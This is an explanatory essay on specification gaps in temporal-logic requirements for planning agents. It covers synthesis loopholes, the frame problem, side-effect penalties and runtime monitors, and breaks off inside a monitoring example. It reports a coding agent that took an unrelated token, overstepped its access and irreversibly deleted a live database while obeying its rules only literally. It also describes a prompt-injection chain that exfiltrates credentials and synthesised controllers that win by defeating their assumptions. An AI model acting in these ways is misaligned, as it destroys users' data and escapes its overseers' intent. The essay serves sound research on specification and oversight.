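# Specification gaps in formal requirements for agents that plan over unenumerated actions

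## What a specification gap is

A specification is a written record of how a system should behave, which a person or a program can check against what the system does. It rarely includes everything the system's stakeholders want. A specification gap is any difference between the behaviour a specification accepts and the behaviour its stakeholders want, so a system can meet every written requirement and still behave in ways they don't want. The risk is greater when the system contains a planner, a component that chooses its own sequence of actions to reach a goal, because the planner may choose actions that the specification's author did not consider.

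### The PocketOS deletion

An incident on 24 April 2026 shows how this happens. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live customer database. The backups were stored close enough to the volume that the same call erased them too. PocketOS had an outage of more than 30 hours, and its founder, Jer Crane, later confirmed that the data had been recovered (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*).

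Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, quotes one of the agent's written rules from its reply to Crane: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of source code, and the rule's two examples, a forced push and a hard reset, are both git operations. The agent deleted the database through a call to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send the provider instructions, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* includes another instruction, never to guess. According to its own later account, the agent had guessed that the volume belonged only to staging.

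Railway also had a rule that an operation runs when an authenticated caller requests it, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request met that rule because its token had access to the whole account. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Railway has since made every deletion through the API reversible for 48 hours.

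The case therefore mixes two failures. If the agent did guess, it broke an instruction, and wording that instruction more precisely might have changed nothing. (Its apology is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can confess fluently without any insight into the cause.) The git rule and the API's rule failed differently, because the deletion satisfied both as written even though nobody at PocketOS wanted it. Press accounts tend to blur this difference. Chandler and Farrant each describe the git rule as a ban on destructive commands in general, which is presumably what its author meant, but the rule as written covers only git commands.

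### Traces, propositions and temporal operators

The desired behaviour of a system is what its stakeholders want and do not want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, PocketOS wanted a routine task in the test environment to leave its customer records intact. The specification states part of the desired behaviour in a form that can be checked, as the git rule did. The planner chooses the actions. A classical planner searches a fixed list of actions whose preconditions and effects its designers supplied, as when a warehouse robot works out a route. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built on a language model as one that interprets the user's intent and generates multi-step sequences of actions at run time. Cursor's agent was this kind of planner.

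A trace is the recorded sequence of a system's actions and observations. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for checking the conduct of tool-using agents, records each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the trace. One entry might contain "read_file", "settings.txt", the file's contents and the step number 3. An atomic proposition is a basic true-or-false statement about one moment, such as "the agent deletes a volume at this step".

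Temporal logic combines these statements into requirements about what happens over time. Its linear form began as a way to specify computer programs, and roboticists later adopted it for motion plans (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023, *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*). It mainly uses four operators. In the examples below, ¬ means "not", the arrow means "if … then", and the system is an agent that looks after cloud storage.

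| Operator | True at a given step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p is true at that step and at every later one | G ¬wipe: the agent never wipes the production volume |
| F p (eventually) | p is true at that step or at some later one | F report: sooner or later the agent files a report |
| X p (next) | a next step exists and p is true there | G(delete → X log): a log entry comes straight after every deletion |
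| p U q (until) | q is true at that step or some later one, and p is true at every step from here until then | ¬delete U approve: the agent deletes nothing before someone approves |

Elkoussy and Perez use a strong version of X, which is false at the end of a finite trace, so a run that stops on a deletion breaks the logging rule. Similarly, p U q requires q to hold at some point in the run. A run in which the agent deletes nothing and nobody approves anything therefore violates ¬delete U approve, although most people would call that run harmless. An author who means only "no deletion without prior approval" needs weak until (W), which also accepts runs where p holds to the end.

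The choice of atomic propositions can change a formula's meaning just as much. In AgentLTL, the predicate Called(cite) is true of a trace if a call to the tool "cite" occurs anywhere in it. The formula G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) therefore accepts a run that cites first and searches afterwards, even though it appears to require a citation after every search. The language lets an author write predicates that depend on the step, which can express the stronger requirement, but someone has to notice that they are needed.

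### The gap as a difference between two sets

Sogokon and colleagues point out that formal methods usually identify a property with a set of traces. A system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. Let D be the set of traces the stakeholders desire, and S the set the specification accepts. A perfect specification would make the two sets equal. The specification gap is the difference between them, which has two parts.

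S minus D is the set of traces that the specification accepts but the stakeholders do not want. The PocketOS rule can be written roughly as G(destructive_git → requested), which means that whenever the agent runs a destructive git command, the user has requested it. As far as the published accounts show, no step on 24 April was a destructive git command. The "if" part was therefore false at every step, which made the formula true throughout, so the trace that destroyed the database lies in S minus D.

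The set D minus S contains the traces that the stakeholders want but the specification forbids. One example is the uneventful run that violates ¬delete U approve. If PocketOS had responded to the incident with a blanket G ¬delete, a legitimate clean-up of scratch files would be another. Such errors make the agent less useful, and they can also make it less safe when the forbidden trace is the one that would have prevented harm.

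A proof of conformance shows that B, the set of traces the system can produce, lies inside S. The stakeholders need B to lie inside D, which follows from the proof only if the system can produce no trace in S minus D. In a typical result, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if a trace satisfies the specification and the enforcement algorithm returns a tool call, the lengthened trace also satisfies the specification. That result does not refer to D. Elkoussy and Perez likewise warn that a high score on their own compliance measure does not make a mis-specified procedure safe. Aviation's Overarching Properties treat intent and correctness as separate claims for this reason. An assume-guarantee contract narrows the correctness claim further, since the component's guarantee applies only while its environment satisfies a stated assumption.

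Such proofs are still useful because they confine any remaining unwanted behaviour to S minus D. They can also remain adequate in practice for years despite a gap, as long as the system cannot produce the traces in it. For example, a rule about git commands may work well for an agent that can only edit code and run git. If that agent is later given a network connection and a token, B grows while the formula stays the same.

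Other fields have their own names for the problem. In safety engineering, *Safe AI* (2022) calls a discrepancy between intended and specified functionality a "semantic gap", and traces it to unpredictable surroundings, the system's complexity and the transfer of decisions that would otherwise call for human intuition or ethical judgement. In software engineering, Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the gap between what a user means and what a program does an "intent gap". Its two measures of a specification's quality, soundness and completeness, match the two halves of the set difference. A specification is sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, which makes D minus S empty, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour, which makes S minus D empty.

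Lahiri gives an example of an incomplete two-line specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. The first line required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the second ruled out repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an empty list satisfies both lines for any inputs, so a program that always returns one would pass a full mathematical verification. Automated testing exposed the flaw, and the repair was to change "if" to "if and only if" in the first line.

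The reviewers could agree on that repair because everyone knows what "elements in common" means. In general, D is harder to pin down. Lahiri notes that a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could call for 1, 2, 3, 4 or for 1, 3, 4, and that only the user can say which is right. Some wishes cannot be expressed as a set of traces. For example, nobody can judge from one trace whether a robot took the shortest route, because that depends on the other routes it could have taken. Sogokon and colleagues class this as a hyperproperty, a requirement on whole collections of traces. The two-set picture is therefore a simplification, but it suffices for most requirements that engineers write in temporal logic.

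### Four kinds of unlisted action

An unlisted action is anything a planner can do that the specification does not list. Such actions can arise in four ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

The most obvious case is a new type of action. Someone connects another tool, and the planner can now do something that was impossible when the author wrote the rules. This happens constantly to agents built on language models. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked tools published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which agents find and call outside services. It counted about 4,888 tools in January 2025 and about 177,000 in February 2026. Over the 16 months it studied, tools that modify their environment rather than only observe it rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

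A familiar action can also take unforeseen arguments. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes an agent that calls a funds-transfer tool with a stale or ambiguous account number. The specification's author had listed the tool and expected the agent to use it. The harm comes from the account number, which no filter on the agent's language can intercept and a check on tool names would miss.

An agent can also combine listed actions in new ways. Chen and colleagues include chains of benign actions that add up to harm among their classes of failure. In their example, an attacker hides instructions in a report on a software project, and an agent summarising the project's reports reads a file of credentials and sends the contents to an outside address. Reading files and making network requests are both routine for such an agent, and the log shows only a series of legitimate-looking calls. The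 PocketOS agent carried out a comparable chain with no attacker involved when it opened a file, took a token and called an API.

Finally, a planner may make a tool at run time. Whoever wrote the requirements could not have listed that tool by name, because it did not exist yet. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a software-engineering agent that is prompted to consider, after each step, whether to write itself a new tool for the problem. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers systems that synthesise functions when the existing ones fall short, and it warns that new tools need validation and documentation before an agent relies on them.

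The boundaries between these kinds depend on the level of description. The call to Railway was a new type of action for the author of a rule about git, but for someone who had listed "run a shell command" as a permitted tool, it would be a listed action with an unforeseen argument. If the agent writes a script and runs it through the shell, the script is also a new tool. A list of permitted tools therefore gives little assurance when one of them can do almost anything. Such general-purpose tools made up half of the downloads in *How are AI agents used?* by the end of the period, up from 41%.

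### Counting plans, and the reply from properties

Specification writers cannot keep up by making longer lists, because the number of possible plans grows too quickly. Suppose a planner has five tools, each usable in only one way, and every plan has exactly six steps. There are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible plans, which a program could check in moments and a determined team could read. If the planner gains one tool with 1,000 distinguishable uses, such as 1,000 different argument values, each step has 1,005 options and there are 1,005⁶, or about 10¹⁸, possible plans. Checking them at a million plans a second would take roughly 33,000 years. Even the plans that use the new tool exactly once number 18.75 million, which is 1,200 times the original total. A command shell has far more than 1,000 uses, and real agents often take far more than six steps.

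Conventional security practice assumes that engineers can define acceptable behaviour precisely enough before deployment. Chen and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when behaviour emerges at run time from model outputs, retrieved documents, tool results, stored memory and underspecified user requests.

Defenders of formal methods can reasonably reply that there are too many plans to list, but temporal logic does not require a list. A formula constrains a property of traces, and it is either true or false on every trace where someone can evaluate its propositions. The one-line requirement G ¬production_data_lost rules out losing production data by any means, including git, a cloud API, a shell script or a tool that the agent wrote five minutes earlier. It is the same length for 10¹⁸ plans as for 15,625. If PocketOS had enforced this requirement instead of the git rule, the trace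 of 24 April would have fallen outside S.

The reply is correct, but it moves the difficulty to choosing properties that capture what matters and telling in time whether they hold. A formula gives the same verdict on any two traces that agree, step by step, on its atomic propositions. For example, G ¬production_data_lost does not prohibit an agent from copying the customer records to a public address, since nothing is lost. A checker also has to evaluate the proposition early enough to prevent a violation. To block the call, it would have needed the information that this volume served the live system, which the agent had got wrong.

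### When incompleteness does harm

No choice of properties will capture everything. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a survey of open problems from a British research programme on autonomous systems, describes incompleteness as a common property of specifications, because people can cope with a complex system only through abstraction, which leaves out detail. The desired behaviour also changes after the specification is finished, as the system's surroundings change or users come to trust it more or less than before.

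In their account, whether the missing detail does harm depends on what the specification is for. Incompleteness is an advantage when engineers write a specification to explore a system and learn about its constraints, because a rough specification gives useful feedback for little work. It becomes a problem when they want to prove something. For example, an incomplete specification of an infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's bloodstream, led a verifier to report a nonexistent fault, and removing the false alarm required a much more complex specification.

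Specification gaps also cause problems in synthesis, where a program constructs a controller directly from the requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. The specification did not define how walls behave, so the synthesiser allowed for the worst case, in which walls move and strike the robot, and reported that no controller could meet the requirement. The outcome changed once the engineers added the assumption that walls do not move, which a human worker given the same instruction would have made without being told.

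In both of these examples, the verifier raised an alarm or the synthesiser failed, and an engineer went to look for the missing detail. A gap that makes the specification too permissive produces no such signal, because the check succeeds. Abeywickrama and colleagues also consider an automated car in a market square full of people who wander across its path. The safest option is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, and on a busy day that may mean not moving at all. If the specification is only G ¬collision, the stationary car satisfies it, and a verifier will report that the requirement holds.

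## How a plan can satisfy a formula and defeat its purpose

The stationary car in the market square satisfies G ¬collision, and nobody specified that it must also reach a destination. A missing constraint is the simplest way for a plan to satisfy a formula and defeat its purpose. A plan can also satisfy a conditional requirement by making the condition false, or pass a check because the checker's model leaves out what one of the available actions does. Engineers have repairs for all three problems, but every repair still requires someone to list something in advance.

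### A missing constraint

An arbiter is a component that shares one resource, such as a memory bus, between several clients. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, discuss an arbiter with two clients. Client 1 asks for the resource by raising a signal r1, and the arbiter grants it by raising g1. The signals r2 and g2 do the same for client 2. The specification is:

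G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) ∧ G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G(r2 → F g2)

In words, the arbiter never grants both clients the resource at once, and it eventually answers every request from either of them.

Most engineers would expect this to produce an arbiter that waits for a request and then responds. A synthesis tool may indeed return one, but it may also return an arbiter that ignores its inputs and grants the resource to each client in turn for ever. Suppose that nobody ever asks for anything:

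| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 and r2 | false | false | false | false |
| g1 | true | false | true | false |
| g2 | false | true | false | true |

The two grants never coincide, so the first part of the formula holds. The other two parts hold because r1 and r2 are false throughout. They would hold for any pattern of requests, since each client will always receive another grant. Whether the unrequested grants matter depends on the resource. On a memory bus they waste a little time, but if a grant unlocks a medicine cabinet, the arbiter keeps unlocking it for people who never asked. Similarly, a customer-service agent could satisfy G(complaint → F refund) by refunding everybody.

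Kress-Gazit and Torfah, like Lahiri, call a specification complete if it admits no implementation that violates the user's intent, so nobody can define completeness formally. Even the arbiter that waits for requests includes a decision its user never made. When both clients make requests at the same time, the implementation in their example serves client 1 first, and a user who objects has to add another requirement.

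To exclude the alternating arbiter, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing "if" with "if and only if", which gives G(r1 ↔ F g1) for client 1. Read literally, this is too strong. At any step where client 1 is not asking, the formula requires F g1 to be false, which rules out every later grant. A client that stays silent for one step and then asks can never receive an answer, so no arbiter can satisfy the formula for every pattern of requests. A version that works uses weak until:

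(¬g1 W r1) ∧ G(g1 → X(¬g1 W r1))

Client 1 receives no grant before its first request, and after each grant it receives no other until it asks again. Together with the matching formula for client 2, this excludes idle grants, and an arbiter can still satisfy both formulas. They still allow an arbiter to take a million steps to respond, and excluding that would require a separate constraint.

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) propose penalising unnecessary grants and having the synthesis tool minimise the total penalty. They argue that specifying every situation in which the arbiter should not grant is tedious and error-prone, and that the specification then describes how the system should work instead of what it should do. In their example, the arbiter must answer requests immediately, so any grant without a simultaneous request is unnecessary.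 If the requirement used F (eventually) instead, a late but legitimate grant could incur the same penalty, and the engineer would have to define the penalty in terms of outstanding requests. The method saves the engineer from listing situations, but someone still has to notice that unnecessary grants are undesirable.

### Making the assumption false

Engineers also make the opposite mistake and write specifications that no controller can meet. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give their arbiter another input, a, and allow grants only while a is true. No arbiter can then guarantee an answer to every request, because a might stay false forever. They make the specification achievable by adding the assumption GF a, which means that a is true infinitely often.

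The specification now has the form A → G, where A is the assumption and G stands for the guarantee rather than for "always". This is reasonable for an arbiter that has no influence over a. It causes trouble when the system can affect its own assumption, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. Consider a robot that must keep delivering parcels as long as a door stays open:

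| | The door stays open | The door closes at some point |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps delivering | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The robot stops delivering | Violated | Satisfied |

If the robot closes the door itself, it satisfies the specification without delivering anything. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises the owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

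The robot can behave like this without any motive, because a synthesis tool searches for any strategy that satisfies the formula, and nothing in the formula ranks honest delivery above closing the door. Researchers have known of the problem since at least 2008, when Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann observed in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* that a system can satisfy a specification vacuously if it can falsify the assumption. They required that any assumption an engineer adds be one that some implementation of the environment can satisfy.

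Much of the later work concerns Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. Synthesis from unrestricted linear temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas GR(1) has a polynomial algorithm, according to Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*. A GR(1) specification contains assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system, and both can include three kinds of constraint:

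- Initial constraints describe the first step.
- Safety constraints have the form G(…) and restrict each step and the one after it.
- Liveness constraints have the form GF(…) and require something to happen infinitely often.

Maoz and Ringert turned six informal requirements for a Lego forklift, such as "do not run into obstacles", into 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees. Their tool took about two seconds to produce a controller with 3,412 states. The main liveness guarantee required the forklift to drop off cargo infinitely often, unless someone kept pressing the emergency button or low obstacles kept appearing.

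The tool treats synthesis as a game. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the controller then chooses the outputs. The safety constraints determine which moves are legal. The controller wins an infinite game if all its liveness guarantees hold, or if at least one of the environment's liveness assumptions fails. A specification is realisable if the controller has a strategy that wins against every possible environment.

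GR(1) tools use a somewhat stricter form of the implication than the table above does. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this rule with a controller that must grant each request at the next step. The specification assumes that requests keep coming, and that after one request there is no other until the controller has granted it. Under the plain implication, the controller can win by never granting anything. After the first request, the environment breaks the second assumption if it makes another request and the first assumption if it never does. The strict form excludes this strategy, because the controller violates a safety guarantee before the environment has violated anything. But if the engineer relaxes the guarantee from "grant at the next step" to "grant eventually", there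 is no particular step at which the controller has failed, and refusing every request wins again. The delivery robot can still close the door for the same reason, since "keep delivering" is a liveness guarantee.

Real tools do return such strategies. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a maze of six cells, three across and two down, with a robot and a moving obstacle. The robot must visit the upper-left and lower-right corners infinitely often. Walls force it through the two middle cells, so it could not do this if the obstacle stayed there. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle is another robot, which visits the other two corners infinitely often. When they gave this specification to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, it returned a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move up through the middle, drives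 to the lower-left corner and stays there. This keeps the obstacle from reaching one of its destinations, so the assumption fails and the robot satisfies the specification without ever completing its round. If the obstacle does not set off at once, the robot parks in the middle passage instead.

A designer looking at the maze might well notice that one robot can obstruct the other, but *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is much harder to foresee. A simulated robot had to fetch butter and bread from a kitchen and put them on a dining table. Any of its movements might fail, and if they all failed it could deliver nothing, so the specification had to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. The obvious version of this assumption, GF(move → X completed), is too weak. It holds whenever there are infinitely many steps at which the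 robot is not moving, as when it logs each failure before trying again, so it allows every attempt to fail.

One natural repair is to add a flag, pending, which is set when the robot starts to move and cleared only when a move succeeds. The assumption becomes GF(pending → X completed). In one of the strategies that slugs produced from this version, the robot can enter a loop of three states in which it keeps trying to put an item down and never attempts another move. The flag therefore stays set forever, the assumption is false, and the robot no longer has to deliver anything. This specification had passed the realisability check. Although the flag closed the original specification gap, it created a new one by making an assumption about the environment depend on the robot's own bookkeeping.

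### Protecting the assumption

Bloem and colleagues argue that satisfying A → G is only one of four goals for a synthesised system. The system should also do as well as it can when an assumption fails, keep trying when it cannot be sure of success, and allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions. For example, a flight control system might guarantee its service only for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. A → G alone would allow it to stop serving all planes once 100 arrive at the same time, although responding a little more slowly would be better. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches, and none met all four goals.

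Two later methods build cooperation into synthesis. In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) consider a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's own. It can prevent jitter only if the pilot's inputs are well behaved. But the pilot reacts to the stabiliser's forces, so the stabiliser could provoke the pilot into breaking that assumption. Their method ranks the possible relationships between a system and its environment. At the best level, the system can enforce both the assumptions and the guarantees. Further down, it can enforce the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, while always leaving the environment a way to satisfy them. Lower still, it can enforce neither, but it keeps open the possibility that both will hold. The synthesised controller always takes the highest level available and moves up if the environment helps. In the worst case,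 the method takes doubly exponential time, as does ordinary synthesis from linear temporal logic.

Majumdar and colleagues work within GR(1) and require a strategy to be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite history the environment can still satisfy its liveness assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm makes the robot wait its turn, and both robots reach their corners infinitely often. Its running time grows at the same rate as the standard algorithm's. They also show that no extra GR(1) formula could have the same effect because, as with the shortest route, one cannot tell from a single trace whether the requirement holds. The repair therefore has to change the synthesis algorithm.

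Non-conflicting synthesis protects only liveness assumptions. The assumption that a door always stays open is a safety constraint, so the specification's author would need to add a separate guarantee, such as G ¬close_door. That guarantee might not cover a robot that nudges the door shut with a trolley, which would be another missing constraint.

Engineers can also keep the standard algorithm and test for the problem. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language and its tools, calls a specification non-well-separated if a controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from satisfying the assumptions, and describes this as a common problem. To test for it, the tool drops the system's initial and safety guarantees and replaces its liveness guarantee with an impossible one. If the controller can still win from a state that the environment can reach, it must be forcing the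 environment to violate the assumptions. The tool can then identify a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem.

A specification that fails this test can still produce a working controller, as Conner and colleagues found with one of their coffee-machine specifications. They therefore also audit the finished controller, searching its states for loops from which the goal is unreachable. If the audit finds one, their software does not build an executable controller. The audit does not rule out a robot circling forever in a loop that has an exit. Its result also depends on what the engineer labels as the goal. For their quadcopter the label was "finished or failed", so passing the audit shows only that the program can end, not that the mission can succeed.

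For such robots, Conner and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption about success and weakening the guarantee, so that the robot must infinitely often either reach its goal or have an action fail. Of the combinations they tested, only this formulation, used without the pending flag, produced usable controllers in all six comparisons under both ways of encoding the robot's actions. But a robot whose actions keep failing from time to time can satisfy the weaker guarantee forever without delivering anything, even if many of its attempts succeed.

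An assumption can also fail without the system contributing, and engineers can monitor for this and repair the controller when it happens. In *INPROVF*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose new skills for a robot after an assumption has failed, and a formal tool then checks that the specification is realisable with those skills. They tried this on 12 violations. The check shows only that a winning strategy exists, and one also existed for the robot that stopped moving. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) instead weakens the assumptions until they admit the observed behaviour. A weaker assumption is false on fewer traces, so it also leaves the system fewer ways to win by default.

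### An action model that predicts no change

The problems above can arise even when everyone knows exactly what each action does. A checker that examines a plan before execution also has to predict those effects. It starts from a description of the current state, applies a model of each action in turn, and evaluates the formula on the resulting trace. If the model is wrong, the checker may approve a plan that violates the formula when executed.

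An action model has to specify what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. McCarthy and Hayes noticed in 1969 how awkward this is. *AutoFrame* (Rivera and Meyer, 2018) quotes a passage in which they were trying to prove that one person could get into conversation with another, and had to add the hypothesis that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. Such statements are called frame axioms. With n actions and m properties, an author might have to write n × m of them. A modest model with 50 actions and 200 properties could need 10,000, and each new tool could add another 200. The frame problem is how to represent what actions do without writing out all these axioms.

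Raymond Reiter published an influential solution in 1991. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, explain that it needs roughly one axiom per property, or about 200 in the example, where the full set of frame axioms would number up to 10,000. Each one is a successor state axiom. For a property P, it can be written as:

P(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (P(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

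Here s is the current situation and do(a, s) is the situation after action a. The condition γ⁺ covers every way an action can make P true, and γ⁻ covers every way an action can make it false. The axiom therefore means that P is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give the example of being broken. An object is broken after an action if it was fragile and someone just dropped it, if a bomb just exploded next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not a repair.

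The axiom is short because it applies to all actions at once, including any its author never thought of. This depends on what Bacchus and colleagues call a completeness assumption, that the author has listed every cause of a change in P. A planner with unlisted actions can easily violate that assumption.

Suppose PocketOS had used a plan checker of this kind to enforce G ¬lost, where lost(v) means that the data on storage volume v is gone. The author of the model knows two relevant actions, wipe(v) and restore(v), and writes:

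lost(v, do(a, s)) ↔ a = wipe(v) ∨ (lost(v, s) ∧ a ≠ restore(v))

The planner then proposes an action that the author did not list, api_delete(v). Reiter's framework also includes axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions, so api_delete(v) is neither wipe(v) nor restore(v). The first half of the right-hand side is therefore false, and the condition a ≠ restore(v) is true. What remains is:

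lost(v, do(api_delete(v), s)) ↔ lost(v, s)

The data is not lost before the new action, so the model predicts that it will not be lost afterwards. G ¬lost holds on the predicted trace, and the checker approves the plan. The checker concludes, by valid reasoning from a false assumption, that the new action has no effect, rather than treating its effect as unknown.

Requiring explicit preconditions can prevent this. In the version that Bacchus and colleagues use, a successor state axiom applies only to actions that are possible in the current situation, and a separate axiom for each action gives the conditions under which it is possible. If nobody has written one for api_delete, the model makes no prediction about it. A strict checker would then reject the plan, but a less strict one might treat an action with no stated preconditions as always possible. Rejecting unknown names is easy and worth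 doing, but it doesn't help when a listed action has an incomplete description, as is likely for "run a shell command".

The same default exists outside Reiter's logic. In STRIPS, an early and still influential planning language, anything not mentioned in an action's listed effects stays the same. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe this kind of inertia as crucial, because without it a reasoner working under uncertainty would lose too much information. The opposite default, that an unknown action might change anything, would make the checker reject every plan containing one. This would be safe, but it would block most of the useful things a planner can do with a new tool.

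Two related problems affect actions that are on the list. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a light that is on only when two switches are both up or both down, so flipping a switch also changes the light and therefore whether anyone can read in the room. At PocketOS, deleting the volume also erased the backups. Reiter's basic solution excludes general laws that link properties in this way, because they can contain effects that the axioms leave out. Later versions can handle some of these laws. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition required for an action to have its normal effect. A switch turns on a light only if the bulb works, the power line is intact, and so on. Maoz and Ringert built one version of their forklift controller for a robot that pauses two seconds at every step, which gives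 it time to finish lifting. Without the pause, the forklift drove over cargo it should already have picked up.

### Declaring what may change

Software verification has a more direct solution to the frame problem: state what each operation may change and forbid all other changes. In Rivera and Meyer's bank account example, the operation deposit(sum) should increase the balance by that sum and leave the owner, the account number and everything else unchanged. Instead of listing everything that stays the same, the programmer adds the clause "only balance", which means that every other property keeps its old value. Other languages and tools have similar clauses with names such as "modifies" and "assignable".

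If a successor state axiom in an action model omits an effect, the checker assumes that the effect doesn't exist. A verifier, however, checks an "only" clause against the program's code and reports an error if the operation might change a property the programmer left out. Someone therefore learns of the omission, whether the error is a false alarm or reveals a fault.

Someone still has to list the properties that each operation may change, and revise the lists whenever the software changes. Rivera and Meyer built a tool that infers the lists from the code. Its basic rule is that an assignment to a variable changes that variable. The difficult part is aliasing, where two names refer to the same object. If f and a refer to the same object, an instruction that changes part of f also changes part of a, even if a does not appear in it. The tool may list too many properties, to avoid missing any.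 In about 25 seconds it reproduced all 169 clauses that people had written for a library of 8,000 lines, and it took less than four minutes on one of 150,000 lines.

This works well but requires the whole program. An agent that calls a cloud provider usually has no access to the code behind the call, so the clause has to come from the provider's documentation or from somebody's judgement. An inferred clause also describes what the code changes, which may not be what anyone wanted it to change. A tool that analysed Railway's code would presumably have reported, correctly, that deleting a volume could change the backups, but somebody would still have had to read the report and object.

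A team could apply the same idea to a whole task and require that an agent working in staging change only staging files. Like G ¬production_data_lost, this rule covers actions nobody has listed, but someone still has to list the parts of the world that the checker tracks. Rivera and Meyer joke that a deposit also leaves unchanged the number of butterflies flapping their wings in Brazil, and no programming language has a variable for that number.

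### Penalising side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward, have tried to avoid even this list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The paper treats identifying and penalising every possible disruption individually as infeasible, and discusses a general penalty for changing the environment.

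A penalty on change needs a baseline for comparison. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe problems with two obvious choices. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as eating food from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and penalising the agent for making states harder to reach.

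Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured change through the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Apart from a scaling factor, their penalty for taking action a in state s is:

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Breaking a vase rules out any goal that needs the vase intact, so it incurs a penalty if such a goal is in the set. The auxiliary goals do not have to reflect human values, and the method worked in small test environments with goals chosen at random. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of this penalty based on the agent's beliefs as one of five separate objectives, and ranks it above the task reward.

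These penalties remove the need to list harmful actions or effects. Designers still have to choose the baseline, the auxiliary goals, the size of the penalty and which features of the world the agent represents. They also need reasonable predictions of what each action does. If an agent calculates Qᵢ from an action model that predicts no change for api_delete(v), deleting the volume looks the same as doing nothing, every term in the sum is zero, and the agent can erase the database without a penalty.

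## What a temporal-logic monitor sees and what it lets pass

A plan checker has to predict what each action will do, but a runtime monitor has less to predict because it reads the trace while the system runs and reports or blocks violations as they arise. It still needs a translation from raw events into the propositions of its formula, and anything the translation leaves out cannot affect the verdict.

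### From an event to a verdict

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe a monitor called ContrAgent, which sits between an agent and its tools. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent needs approval before it issues a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. The rule can be written as:

(¬refund U approve) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

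Suppose the agent looks up an order, obtains approval and then proposes a refund of $50:

| Event | refund | approve | amount ≤ 42 | State of the automaton | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | false | false | irrelevant | Waiting | Violated so far |
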